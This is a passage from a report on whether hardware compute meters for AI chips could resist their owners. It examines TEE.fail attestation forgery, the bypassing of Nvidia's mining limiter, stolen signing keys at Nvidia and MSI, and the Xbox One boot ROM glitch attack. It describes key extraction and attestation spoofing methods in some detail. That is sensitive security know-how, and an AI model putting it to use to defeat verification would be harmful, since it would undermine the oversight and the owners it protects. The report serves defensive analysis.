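Signing a message can leak the secret key in the same way. The processor looks up entries in a table as it signs, and bits of the key determine which entries it reads. The researchers matched the encrypted entries and reconstructed the key from a single signature. They also had to modify the server's operating system so that the relevant data passed through the module they were watching, which the server's owner could do but a cloud customer could not.

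Intel had earlier used a stronger method on PCs. There, SGX mixed in a value that changed at every write, so the same data was encrypted differently each time, and it checked for altered or replayed memory. Intel dropped these protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance. Memory encryption therefore became weaker just as cloud companies began selling it as a way to protect customers' data from the cloud companies themselves.

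On Intel servers, a program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave approves the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestations. Intel signs this program, but it runs in main memory like any other SGX program. Chuang and colleagues extracted its certification key, which let them approve their own attestation keys and sign any report. The servers had the status "UpToDate", the highest level in Intel's system, so a verifier who rejected machines with old firmware would still have accepted the forgeries.

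Shortly before, researchers had published two related attacks on older DDR4 memory. WireTap came from the same universities, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and The Hacker News (2025) describe the devices. The attack times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

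| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the device does | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Passes the start-up checks, then redirects protected addresses | Corrupted or replayed encrypted memory on Intel and AMD servers |
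| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Extracted Intel's certification key in about 15 minutes |

Battering RAM suggests another way to cheat a meter. If a meter kept its running total in a server's main memory, an owner with a device like Battering RAM might be able to restore an earlier total while the machine was still running. The attack on AMD's firmware TPM also restored an old counter, from the flash chip, but the change took effect only at a restart.

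TEE.fail also affected AMD's newest Epyc servers, which use the Zen 5 design. AMD had added a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key this way. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) later extracted the seed behind that key on third-generation Epyc chips, using only software.

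The researchers chose blockchain networks for several demonstrations because these networks often let anyone join who can present a valid attestation. Secret Network gave every validating computer the same master key, locked inside an SGX program. As with Intel's Fuse Encryption Key, an attacker could get the master key by breaking any one machine that held it. Chuang and colleagues needed to extract only one computer's private key to obtain the master key, which let them read the whole network's confidential data.

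### How unprotected work passed Nvidia's check

A customer who rents a protected Nvidia GPU relies on two attestations. The GPU signs one, which covers its identity and firmware. The host processor, here an Intel chip with TDX, signs the other, which covers the virtual machine that controls the GPU. The customer needs both because the GPU's attestation doesn't cover the software on the host. That software has to protect the customer's data on its way to the GPU and present the attestation of the GPU that will do the work.

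Chuang and colleagues used the key they had extracted from Intel's processor to forge the host's attestation, which let them claim that approved, protected software was running when it was not. For the GPU, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

The certificates, signature and measurements could all pass because they came from a real GPU whose root of trust was intact. The researchers did not extract an Nvidia key, alter the GPU's firmware or open the chip. Even a fresh random challenge might not expose the substitution, because the distant GPU could answer it. The host's attestation was supposed to rule out such a substitution, but that attestation was false.

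The demonstration used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX. The researchers ran two applications, one for interactive programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A customer would have had no sign that the operator could read their data.

The consequences for a compute meter depend on where its parts are. If the counter, the log and the attestation key were all inside the GPU, the Intel key would not help an owner forge a total. Borrowing another GPU's attestation would not help much either if the verifier had a register of every chip and required a separate report from each, because the GPU in use would still have to produce its own.

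A meter would be much more vulnerable if it relied on the host. A verifier might want to know whether a cluster was training a new model or answering users' questions, for example, and host software is an obvious place to record that. An owner who could forge the host's attestation could attach a false description of the work to a true count from the GPU. Existing confidential computing products combine the host processor and the GPU in this way, so a meter adapted from them could have the same weakness even if Nvidia's part were secure.

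### "Out of scope"

Both processor makers replied on the day TEE.fail became public. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. It listed the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because it also considered such attacks out of scope.

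The companies had stated this limit before. Their customers in large data centres have guards, cameras and locked rooms, and the Ritual engineer notes that a stranger would find it very hard to install an interposer in one of Google's buildings. Blockchain projects had adopted the technology for machines in anyone's hands, and some had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. TEE.fail showed that they could no longer count on the expense to deter attackers.

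A metering scheme would make the same mistake if it adopted these products without changing the threat model. The guards in the data centre would work for the owner, who could install the interposer during routine maintenance. The interposer needs to stay in place only long enough to extract the key, so an inspector who arrived a day later would find an ordinary server.

Intel cannot repair the servers already in use. It told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's internal instructions, could not alter the memory encryption. The Ritual engineer notes that Intel did not assign the flaw a CVE number, so an organisation that tracks its exposure through vulnerability databases could miss it.

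The companies' position had not visibly changed by late 2026. In May, Bryant (2026) wrote for Intel in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that outside researchers had not broken guarantees such as confidential computing isolation on its latest platforms. The article analyses five hardware flaws, all in AMD products, and does not mention TEE.fail. The claim makes sense only if it excludes physical attacks. In September, *TEE Anchor* called waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

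Users of the technology have changed more than its makers have. Many now want evidence of where a processor is and who controls it, as well as what it is running. Attestation alone does not show location or control. The Ritual engineer explains that anyone can download Google's published firmware for protected virtual machines and run it at home, and the resulting TDX attestation looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

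Intel has specified a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If someone resets the processor's identity, earlier endorsements no longer apply. When the engineer wrote, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to check that specific processors are in a provider's possession. Every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

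These measures rely on trusting the data centre's operator, but under a metering scheme the verifier distrusts the operator, so the operator's signature would add little. An independent inspector could confirm where each processor was, as Proof of Cloud's witnesses do, but would also have to ensure that nobody fitted an interposer between visits. The engineer already considers it too slow to check processors one by one in large deployments.

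## Nvidia's mining limiter and the 2022 theft of signing certificates

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within fifteen months, mining software had removed almost all of the limit. The limiter is the closest precedent for restricting how people use AI chips, because it involved the same manufacturer, similar hardware and owners who made money by bypassing the restriction.

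In February 2022, while miners were still trying to defeat the limiter, hackers broke into Nvidia's network and stole two certificates for signing Windows drivers. Unlike the researchers who extracted keys from Intel's chips, they didn't need physical access to the hardware.

### How Nvidia tied the limit to the card

At the time, the Ethereum network paid people, called miners, to repeat a calculation that graphics cards do very well. Smith and Cutress (2021) estimated in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that one high-end card earned about $15 a day. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and left few for gamers.

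Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before it launched the GeForce RTX 3060. According to Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver (the software the operating system uses to control it) would recognise Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate range of cards, without display outputs, for professional miners.

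Owners choose which driver to install, so a limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quoted the company as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the GPU and the card's BIOS (its firmware) prevented removal. Nvidia signed both the driver and the BIOS, so editing the limit out of either one would invalidate its signature, and the check was supposed to fail.

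Smith and Cutress saw two weaknesses on the day of the announcement. If miners defeated the check in one driver, everyone with an RTX 3060 could install that driver. Nvidia also had no way to limit cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep an older driver that ran at full speed. A metering scheme would have the same difficulty with AI chips sold before the meter existed.

In a comment below the article, Billy Tallis said he thought Nvidia could build a secure limiter but would struggle to detect when it should apply, since a GPU can't always distinguish a mining program from a scientific one. The same problem affects any rule that applies only to certain work, such as training large models, but not a meter that counts every operation.

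### A driver that Nvidia released by mistake

The first limiter failed less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, without any hacking. In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver contained code for internal use that removed the limiter in some configurations. The card accepted it because it was a genuine driver signed by Nvidia, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*.

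Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies had already spread, and the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it. The damage was limited partly because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. A separate check on the width of the connection between the card and the motherboard also still worked, which mattered because large mining rigs often attach many cards to one computer through narrow connections.

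Each card checked drivers locally and had no way to detect that Nvidia had withdrawn one. A compute meter's remote verifier could refuse reports from a withdrawn version, but the meter's manufacturer could just as easily repeat Nvidia's mistake. Engineers developing a meter will need test versions that switch it off, and if the manufacturer signs one with its production key and releases it, it will work on every chip.

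### How miners recovered the lost speed

In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a second version of the limiter, which it called Lite Hash Rate (the hash rate is the speed of mining). Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that the limit would apply to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, but not to cards people had already bought. Nvidia also revised the RTX 3060, and cards shipped from mid-May needed a new driver with an updated limiter, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. The escaped driver therefore remained a problem only on the first batch of RTX 3060 cards.

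| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the first limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 by mistake | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060, in some Windows configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia introduces the second limiter on newly made cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining programs partly work around it | 68–70% |
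| Early May 2022 | NiceHash releases a full workaround | 100% on all limited cards except two models |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks those two models | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter from its driver | 100% |

The first partial workaround came less than three months after the second version of the limiter went on sale in late May 2021. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported it on 15 August. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. The limiter detected only Ethereum's algorithm and a few close relatives, so it did not slow the other work.

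NiceHash, a mining software company, released the full workaround. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) covered the release on 8 May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from 77 million calculations a second to between 108 and 110 million. This gain of about 40% is less than the doubling expected from lifting a 50% limit, probably because the earlier speed was measured with one of the partial workarounds already in use.

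Two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter and still mined slowly. They had been on the market for less than five months when NiceHash recovered 90% of their mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The unlock came eleven days after news of the full workaround for the other cards.

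NiceHash did not disclose its method. It may have defeated the checks between driver, BIOS and GPU, or it may have changed the mining program so that the limiter no longer detected it. Disguising the work would not help against a compute meter whose counter records every operation, but bypassing the signature checks could let an owner replace the software that reads the counter.

Much of the effort to break the limiter was for money, and its defeat mattered less than it might have because Ethereum mining was slow to pay off and soon ended. By May 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself, according to Tom's Hardware. Ethereum stopped using GPU mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that Nvidia's newest driver no longer contained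 the limit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that Nvidia had left the change out of its release notes.

Nvidia wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners during a shortage, and a limiter that held back part of their mining speed for a year helped somewhat. Partial failure would do more damage to a meter. If owners could hide 20% of their work after three months and all of it after twelve, the meter's records would soon be worthless to a verifier who needed accurate totals.

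Nvidia has since applied the idea to AI. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 5090D, a version of a later gaming card made for China, has limiters for both AI and mining, and a lock against using several cards together.

### The theft of February 2022

The intruders called themselves Lapsus$. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers' Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) describes them as a loosely organised collective that emerged in 2021 and included teenagers. A US government review board found that the group stood out for its ability to break into well-defended organisations.

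Nvidia dated the incident to 23 February 2022. It confirmed in a statement to Fox Business (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*) that the intruder had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information, and had begun leaking them online. Nvidia said it had no evidence of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays.

Lapsus$ claimed to have copied a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter and make its drivers open source, and it threatened to publish more if Nvidia refused. The leak that contained the certificates was about 20 gigabytes, or 2% of the claimed total, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

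The group also threatened to publish a way to bypass the limiter, but apparently never did. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* suggested that arrests had prevented it. NiceHash released a full workaround about ten weeks after the theft. The stolen files could have helped someone understand the limiter, much as leaked source code helped Bittner and colleagues attack the Tegra X2, but no published evidence connects the theft with NiceHash's software.

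### What the two certificates could do

A code-signing certificate links a public key to a company's name. A certificate authority, a company that operating systems trust, vouches for this link. The leak also included the matching secret key, so anyone who downloaded the files could sign software as Nvidia.

Both certificates were for Windows software and had expired. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Windows still accepted them for drivers, which run with the same privileges as the core of the operating system. The first malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that they were used to sign Mimikatz, which steals passwords; Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool that criminals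 also use; and programs for controlling a victim's computer remotely.

GPUs do not use these certificates to check their firmware. Someone with the two certificates could make Windows trust a fake Nvidia driver, but could not sign a false attestation or make a GPU run altered firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* lists firmware and hardware schematics among the material that Lapsus$ reportedly took, but no published account shows that the keys for signing GPU firmware leaked. The theft is evidence of how well a chipmaker protects its secrets and what happens after a signing key leaks, though it did not break the root of trust in any Nvidia chip.

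### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

Windows accepts drivers whose signing certificates have expired, because old printers and graphics cards would otherwise stop working the day a certificate ran out. Software signed while a certificate was valid does not become dangerous when the certificate expires. A timestamp from a trusted service can show that a company signed a driver before the expiry date, but Windows did not require one in every case.

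In 2016 Microsoft began requiring new drivers to pass through its own signing service, with exceptions for compatibility (Microsoft, 2016). Windows would enforce the rule only on fresh installations with Secure Boot switched on. It would also keep allowing drivers signed with certificates that approved authorities had issued before 29 July 2015. Both of Nvidia's leaked certificates were old enough to qualify. According to ThreatDown, the newer one was issued two days before the cutoff.

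Windows did not require a timestamp on signatures made with certificates this old, so it could not distinguish a driver Nvidia signed in 2013 from malware a criminal signed in March 2022. This exception was safe only if nobody but Nvidia held the private keys. As with the rollback attacks on Intel's Management Engine, a rule meant to keep old software working also left an old weakness exploitable.

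### Why revocation is slow

The usual remedy for a stolen certificate is revocation, in which the issuing authority adds it to a public list of untrusted certificates. ThreatDown identifies several obstacles. Authorities normally revoke a certificate only if someone compromises it before it expires. Every computer then has to receive the revocation, usually through a Windows update. Microsoft also had a reason to hesitate, because Nvidia had signed genuine drivers with the same certificates, and blocking them could disable graphics cards that people still used. In the meantime, a Microsoft vice president published advice on how administrators could restrict which Nvidia drivers their machines would load.

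Microsoft stopped trusting this whole class of certificates by default only in April 2026, four years after the leak. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) traces the problem to a programme from the early 2000s, under which outside authorities issued the certificates and each driver maker looked after its own secret keys. This led to abuse and theft. Microsoft closed the programme in 2021, and all the certificates have since expired, but Windows still trusted them in some circumstances. Microsoft now tests drivers and signs them with keys it holds itself.

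Even in 2026 Microsoft moved cautiously. It studied billions of records of drivers loading on customers' machines over two years, and drew up a list of reputable old drivers that Windows would still accept. Each PC starts in an evaluation mode, which records the drivers that the new policy would block but lets them run. The PC begins to enforce the policy only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading such a driver. If one loads, the count starts again, so a machine that regularly loads an unapproved driver may never enforce the policy.

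Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* also explains how the machine's owner can turn the policy off. The owner has to change the computer's firmware settings. This stops malware from turning the policy off, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to load a false driver.

The verifier of a compute meter could act much faster than Microsoft because it would not have to update anything on the owner's computer. It could reject reports from firmware signed with a stolen key on the day it learned of the theft. But if the manufacturer had signed the genuine firmware with the same key, the verifier would also reject reports from honest owners, some of them running clusters of 100,000 chips. Those owners would press for time to update, and a dishonest owner could keep using the stolen key in the meantime.

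### MSI's leaked keys, 2023

In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and later published it. The security company Binarly found firmware signing keys in the files, along with secret keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on start-up firmware.

MSI could create new keys for future products, but in machines already sold, neither MSI nor Intel could change the fuses that hold the hash of the old public key. Those machines will accept firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as they work. An attacker still has to write the firmware to the flash chip, but the machine's owner can easily do that.

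Anyone with the leaked key can sign replacement firmware for an affected MSI machine, without needing the Management Engine flaw that coreboot users had to exploit. Computer makers generate their own Boot Guard keys, so the leak did not expose the keys Intel uses to sign the Management Engine's firmware.

Microsoft could eventually withdraw trust from Nvidia's certificates because Windows keeps its rules for trusting certificates in software. MSI's leak had the same lasting effect as an unpatchable flaw, such as the one in the Tegra X1's boot ROM, even though Boot Guard's circuitry and code worked as Intel intended.

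### One theft for every chip

An attacker who extracts attestation keys has to repeat the work on each chip, but a stolen signing key defeats secure boot on every chip that trusts it. The thief doesn't have to touch the chips, so an inspector would find no soldering marks or missing chips.

| Stolen secret | Where the thief finds it | What it gives the thief | How others can withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|
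| Attestation key of one chip | Inside the chip | False reports in that chip's name | The verifier strikes one chip off its register |
| Driver-signing key | The manufacturer's computers | Drivers that the operating system accepts | Revocation and an update on every computer |
| Firmware-signing key whose hash is in fuses or boot ROM | The manufacturer's computers | Firmware that every chip of the design accepts | New chips, unless the designers included a replacement key |
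| Key behind the manufacturer's root certificate | The manufacturer's computers | Certificates for false attestation keys | The verifier stops trusting the root, and the manufacturer certifies every genuine chip again |

The damage from a stolen firmware-signing key would depend on how the chip produces its attestations. Recent AMD and Intel designs tie the attestation key to a version number, so a thief could sign altered firmware with the highest version number and obtain a valid attestation key. Buhren and colleagues did this without a stolen key, but they needed a glitch.

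Nvidia's H100, which ties the key to measurements of the firmware, might also run the altered firmware, but its report would show measurements that are not on Nvidia's published list. To avoid detection, the thief would also have to tamper with the list or find a flaw in the code that takes the measurements.

Theft of the root certificate's private key would be more serious, because the thief could generate an attestation key on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a real GPU. To prevent this, a verifier could record the public half of each chip's permanent identity key at the factory and accept only attestation keys that trace back to a recorded key. The verifier would then no longer have to rely on the manufacturer's certificates after delivery.

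Manufacturers can also limit the damage from a single theft. Intel changes the Management Engine's signing key with each major generation, so a leaked key should affect only one generation. Lapsus$ took files from Nvidia's corporate network, and there is no public evidence that it reached a secured facility like the one where Intel keeps its signing keys. A government trying to evade a treaty would have more resources than Lapsus$, and might find it cheaper to break into one chipmaker than to open thousands of chips.

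A metering scheme could require two signatures on the meter's firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the verifier. If the two held their keys separately, a thief would have to steal both keys to sign altered firmware. The second signature would also guard against a mistake like driver 470.05 if the verifier tested each release before signing it.

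## The Xbox One, 2013 to 2026: a design built against its owner that lasted twelve years

Microsoft began selling the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its root of trust until March 2026. The Nintendo Switch, which also had to resist its own owners, lasted less than fourteen months. The Xbox One lasted longer even though it uses a version of AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), which researchers glitched on server chips after a few hours of searching. The console is the best evidence that a manufacturer can keep determined owners out for a long time, though it may have lasted so long partly because few people tried to break it.

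### An attack had to cost more than ten games

Tony Chen led the development of the Xbox One's security from 2011 to 2013, according to his profile on Microsoft's website. Chen (2019) pointed out in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had modified every earlier games console to run pirated games, although manufacturers had designed nearly all of them to prevent it.

Piracy is expensive for console makers because they sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's account of Chen's talk, explains that his team therefore treated the owner as the attacker. The team trusted only the main chip, whose circuits were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost. An owner could replace any other part with an imitation, so the team did not trust data from the flash memory, hard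 disk, disc drive or working memory. The team also assumed that owners would probe and tamper with every pin.

The team wanted to make hacking a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that most people would be better off buying the games. It did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chipmakers use to analyse their own products.

This limit suits a person with one console, but many owners can share the cost of the research. The figure also depends on what the owner stands to gain, and anyone hiding work on an AI cluster would gain far more than $600.

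### AMD's processor with Microsoft's code

Microsoft and AMD designed the Xbox One's main chip together. According to *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page by Emily, Torus and tuxuser on a hobbyist research site, AMD's security core is on the same silicon as the main processor. AMD specifies that this core runs TrustZone, Arm's system for separating secure software from ordinary software, but on the Xbox One it appears to run Microsoft's own code instead.

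According to Hacker News user mike_hearn's summary of the 2026 talk that revealed the break, Microsoft wrote all of the Xbox One's earliest start-up code from scratch, though the chip or firmware supplier normally writes this code. The console shares its security hardware with AMD's PSP family but has a different boot ROM, so the years it went unbroken are no evidence that the boot ROM in AMD's server chips is strong.

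The Xbox One also uses attestation, proving to Microsoft's online service, Xbox Live, that it is a genuine console in a secure state. Microsoft can exclude consoles that fail, much as the verifier of a compute meter would exclude chips that fail.

### Layers that Microsoft could afford to lose

Microsoft expected attackers to break some of the console's software. According to the talk's abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), applications, the kernel, the hypervisor and the system firmware each had its own protection. Their keys changed between versions, so an attacker who broke one version could not use it to decrypt or run later ones.

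Several other measures limited the damage from any one break. Fuses prevented rollback. Each key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it. The chip decrypted games and re-encrypted them with a different key before putting them in working memory. Updates replaced the operating system's read-only files as a whole, so restarting the console returned it to a trusted state.

A 2024 exploit called Collateral Damage tested this approach by using an app from Microsoft's store to take over the part of the system that runs apps, on the Xbox One and its successors. It gave owners control only of that part, so it did not allow piracy, as De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft fixed the flaw, removed the app from its store and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap*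 (2024).

Microsoft could not repair the boot ROM this way, so it put its strongest defences there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* and The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post about the talk, describe most of them.

| Defence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Only about 19 kilobytes of code, heavily reviewed | To leave no software bug for an attacker to find |
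| Two signatures on the next stage, using different algorithms | To keep out an attacker who had defeated only one of them |
| Memory protection that confined each part of the start-up code to its own region | To limit what an attacker could reach after taking over one part |
| Random pauses in 37 places, making up about half of the instructions the ROM ran | To make it hard to time a glitch |
| No debug ports, and status codes switched off by fuses | To hide how far start-up had got |
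| 13 checkpoints with a running hash of the completed steps | To detect a skipped step and restart the chip |
| Error-correcting bits stored with the code | To detect instructions that had changed on the way to the processor |

The boot ROM's code never leaked. Somebody eventually recovered it by photographing the chip under an electron microscope and converting the images into bits, a kind of laboratory work Chen's team had decided not to defend against. But the design's security did not depend on keeping the code secret. Hackers who read the boot ROMs of Nvidia's Tegra X1 and X2 found flaws they could use, but according to mike_hearn, the Xbox One's boot ROM had none.

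### Two glitches in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher known for his work on the original Xbox, presented the break at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 and called it Bliss. He had started in early 2024, according to The CyberSec Guru, and had never glitched hardware before.

At first he couldn't tell what the chip was doing during start-up, so he measured small changes in its power use. These revealed some of the ROM's structure and the random pauses. He then used a glitch to make the ROM skip its check of the fuses that disabled the status codes. With the codes back on, he could see how far each attempt got.

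Gaasedelen next targeted the moment when the ROM copies the beginning of the next boot stage from flash memory. He could write anything to the flash. Before the ROM checked any signature, a well-timed glitch left some of his data in the processor where an address should have been, and the processor jumped to a place he had chosen.

On many chips this would have been enough, but here the memory protection confined his code to one small region. He needed another glitch, earlier in the same start-up, to stop the ROM from turning the protection on. Adding it changed the conditions for the later glitch, so he had to search for that glitch's timing again. The search took millions of restarts and wore out several flash chips.

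Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of success at about 1% for each glitch. Both have to work in the same start-up, so if the two are independent, the combined chance is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

These odds apply only after the attacker has found good settings. The tuning campaigns took from about 100,000 restarts to several million.

Press reports differ on the odds that a single attempt succeeds. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* repeats an estimate as low as one in a million, but the attack's speed makes one in 10,000 more believable. The CyberSec Guru reports that a success took one to 30 minutes. An average wait of 30 minutes would require five to six attempts a second at odds of one in 10,000, and more than 500 a second at one in a million. The one-in-a-million estimate may come from the tuning.

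The attack gave Gaasedelen complete control of the PSP. He copied the contents of the fuses and made the chip's encryption hardware decrypt the later boot stages. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, notes that an attacker can load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor and the operating system, and can decrypt games. An owner with the same control over a metered chip might not need to extract the attestation key, because the chip's hardware could sign a false total.

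Like the flaw in the Tegra X1's boot ROM, this one cannot be patched. In effect, the designers had assumed that their countermeasures would catch any glitch that mattered. The countermeasures made a single glitch nearly useless but did not stop two used together.

Repeating the attack is much easier than discovering it was. It takes cheap electronics, a few soldered wires and the removal of some small components, although the glitches must succeed again every time the console starts. TechSpot reported speculation that somebody might turn the method into a modchip. Gaasedelen demonstrated it as research and said he wanted to help people repair and preserve old consoles, not pirate games. A wait of up to half an hour at each start would put off many players, but it would matter little in a data centre whose servers run for weeks between restarts.

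### Later consoles

Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or One X. According to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect voltage glitches by the end of 2014, and later models use separate processors for resets and security. *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft conference talk (Weston 2018), also lists glitch protection as a feature of the One X.

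Gaasedelen suspects an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the detectors, but he has no plans to try. Nobody has publicly shown whether the later models would withstand the same effort.

Another defence is to run the same program on two processor cores and stop the chip if their results differ. One reply to mike_hearn says the Switch 2 does this in its boot and security processors. Another suggests running the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that a single glitch would hit them at different points in the program. A third points out that an attacker could try to glitch both.

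It also helps Microsoft that the hack is limited to one model. A hacked console can hide what it is running, but mike_hearn notes that Microsoft's servers can still recognise it as a 2013 machine. Microsoft could refuse to serve that model, but doing so would also lock out every honest owner.

### Why it took twelve years

Good design explains part of the delay. People who had the boot ROM's code could not find a bug in it, and the 2024 software exploit did not allow piracy. One glitch during the key check was enough to break AMD's server chips, while the Xbox One required two glitches and about two years of work.

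Owners also had less reason to attack the Xbox One than most consoles. Many of its games ran on Windows PCs, which were an easier target for pirates and cheats. Microsoft also offered a developer mode that let owners run home-made programs, including emulators of older consoles. One user in the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls a Microsoft developer describing this mode as a deliberate way to discourage hacking. The mode gave hobbyists what they wanted and separated them from pirates, who could otherwise have used their discoveries.

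Microsoft opened developer mode to the public only in 2016, so that mode cannot explain why the console went unhacked before then. The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One, also with a custom AMD chip. Chen counted it as uncracked in 2019, but The CyberSec Guru includes it among the consoles that hackers broke while the Xbox One remained unbroken. Sony offered its owners no comparable developer mode, so the difference could have come from Microsoft's design or from the weaker incentive to hack a console that had one. Hackers have kept working on Sony's machines, and TweakTown's *A jailbroken PS5 can now run original Xbox games* (2026) describes one use that owners have found for a hacked PlayStation 5.

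Developer mode would be hard to copy in a metering scheme. Microsoft could let people run their own programs without losing many game sales. A verifier cannot remove the temptation to break an AI chip's security by letting the owner do some computing unrecorded, because the verifier needs a record of that computing.

The twelve years the Xbox One lasted are a poor measure of the effort needed to break it. Gaasedelen said in his talk that other researchers had tried and failed, but the successful attempt started ten years after launch, and one person, new to glitching, finished it in about two years. He benefited from better tools and from earlier work, such as the recovered boot ROM code. A company or state with a strong reason to break a chip could assign a whole team and start on the day the chip was delivered.

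A chip's long survival can be misleading, as a much older Sony chip shows. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, reports that a modder broke the PlayStation 2's security chip only in September 2026, after four years of reverse engineering. But hackers had long since found other ways to run pirated games on the console, so few people needed to break the chip.

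My own estimate would be no better than a guess at how many of the twelve years belong to each cause.

AI tools are now reducing the work these attacks take. Gaasedelen used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM and the hardware around it, which let him simulate attacks without much test equipment. By October 2026, *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) was describing relatively unskilled people who used AI tools to get round console protections. Attackers lacked this help for most of the Xbox One's twelve years, so a chip of similar quality released today would probably not last as long against the same number of people.

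## How long the protections lasted

The table below compares the main protections by time to first public break, measured from a product's first sale to the first published defeat of the protection. Dates are rounded to the nearest month, so a figure may be off by about a tenth of a year.

| Protection | First sale | First public break | Years | Can a patch fix it? | Class-wide? | Physical access to each chip? |
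|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine 11, signed code only | August 2015 | November 2017 | 2.3 | Yes, but owners can restore the old firmware | Yes | Only where the flash chip is locked |
| Nintendo Switch, Tegra X1 boot ROM | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | No | Yes | Yes, a USB cable at every start |
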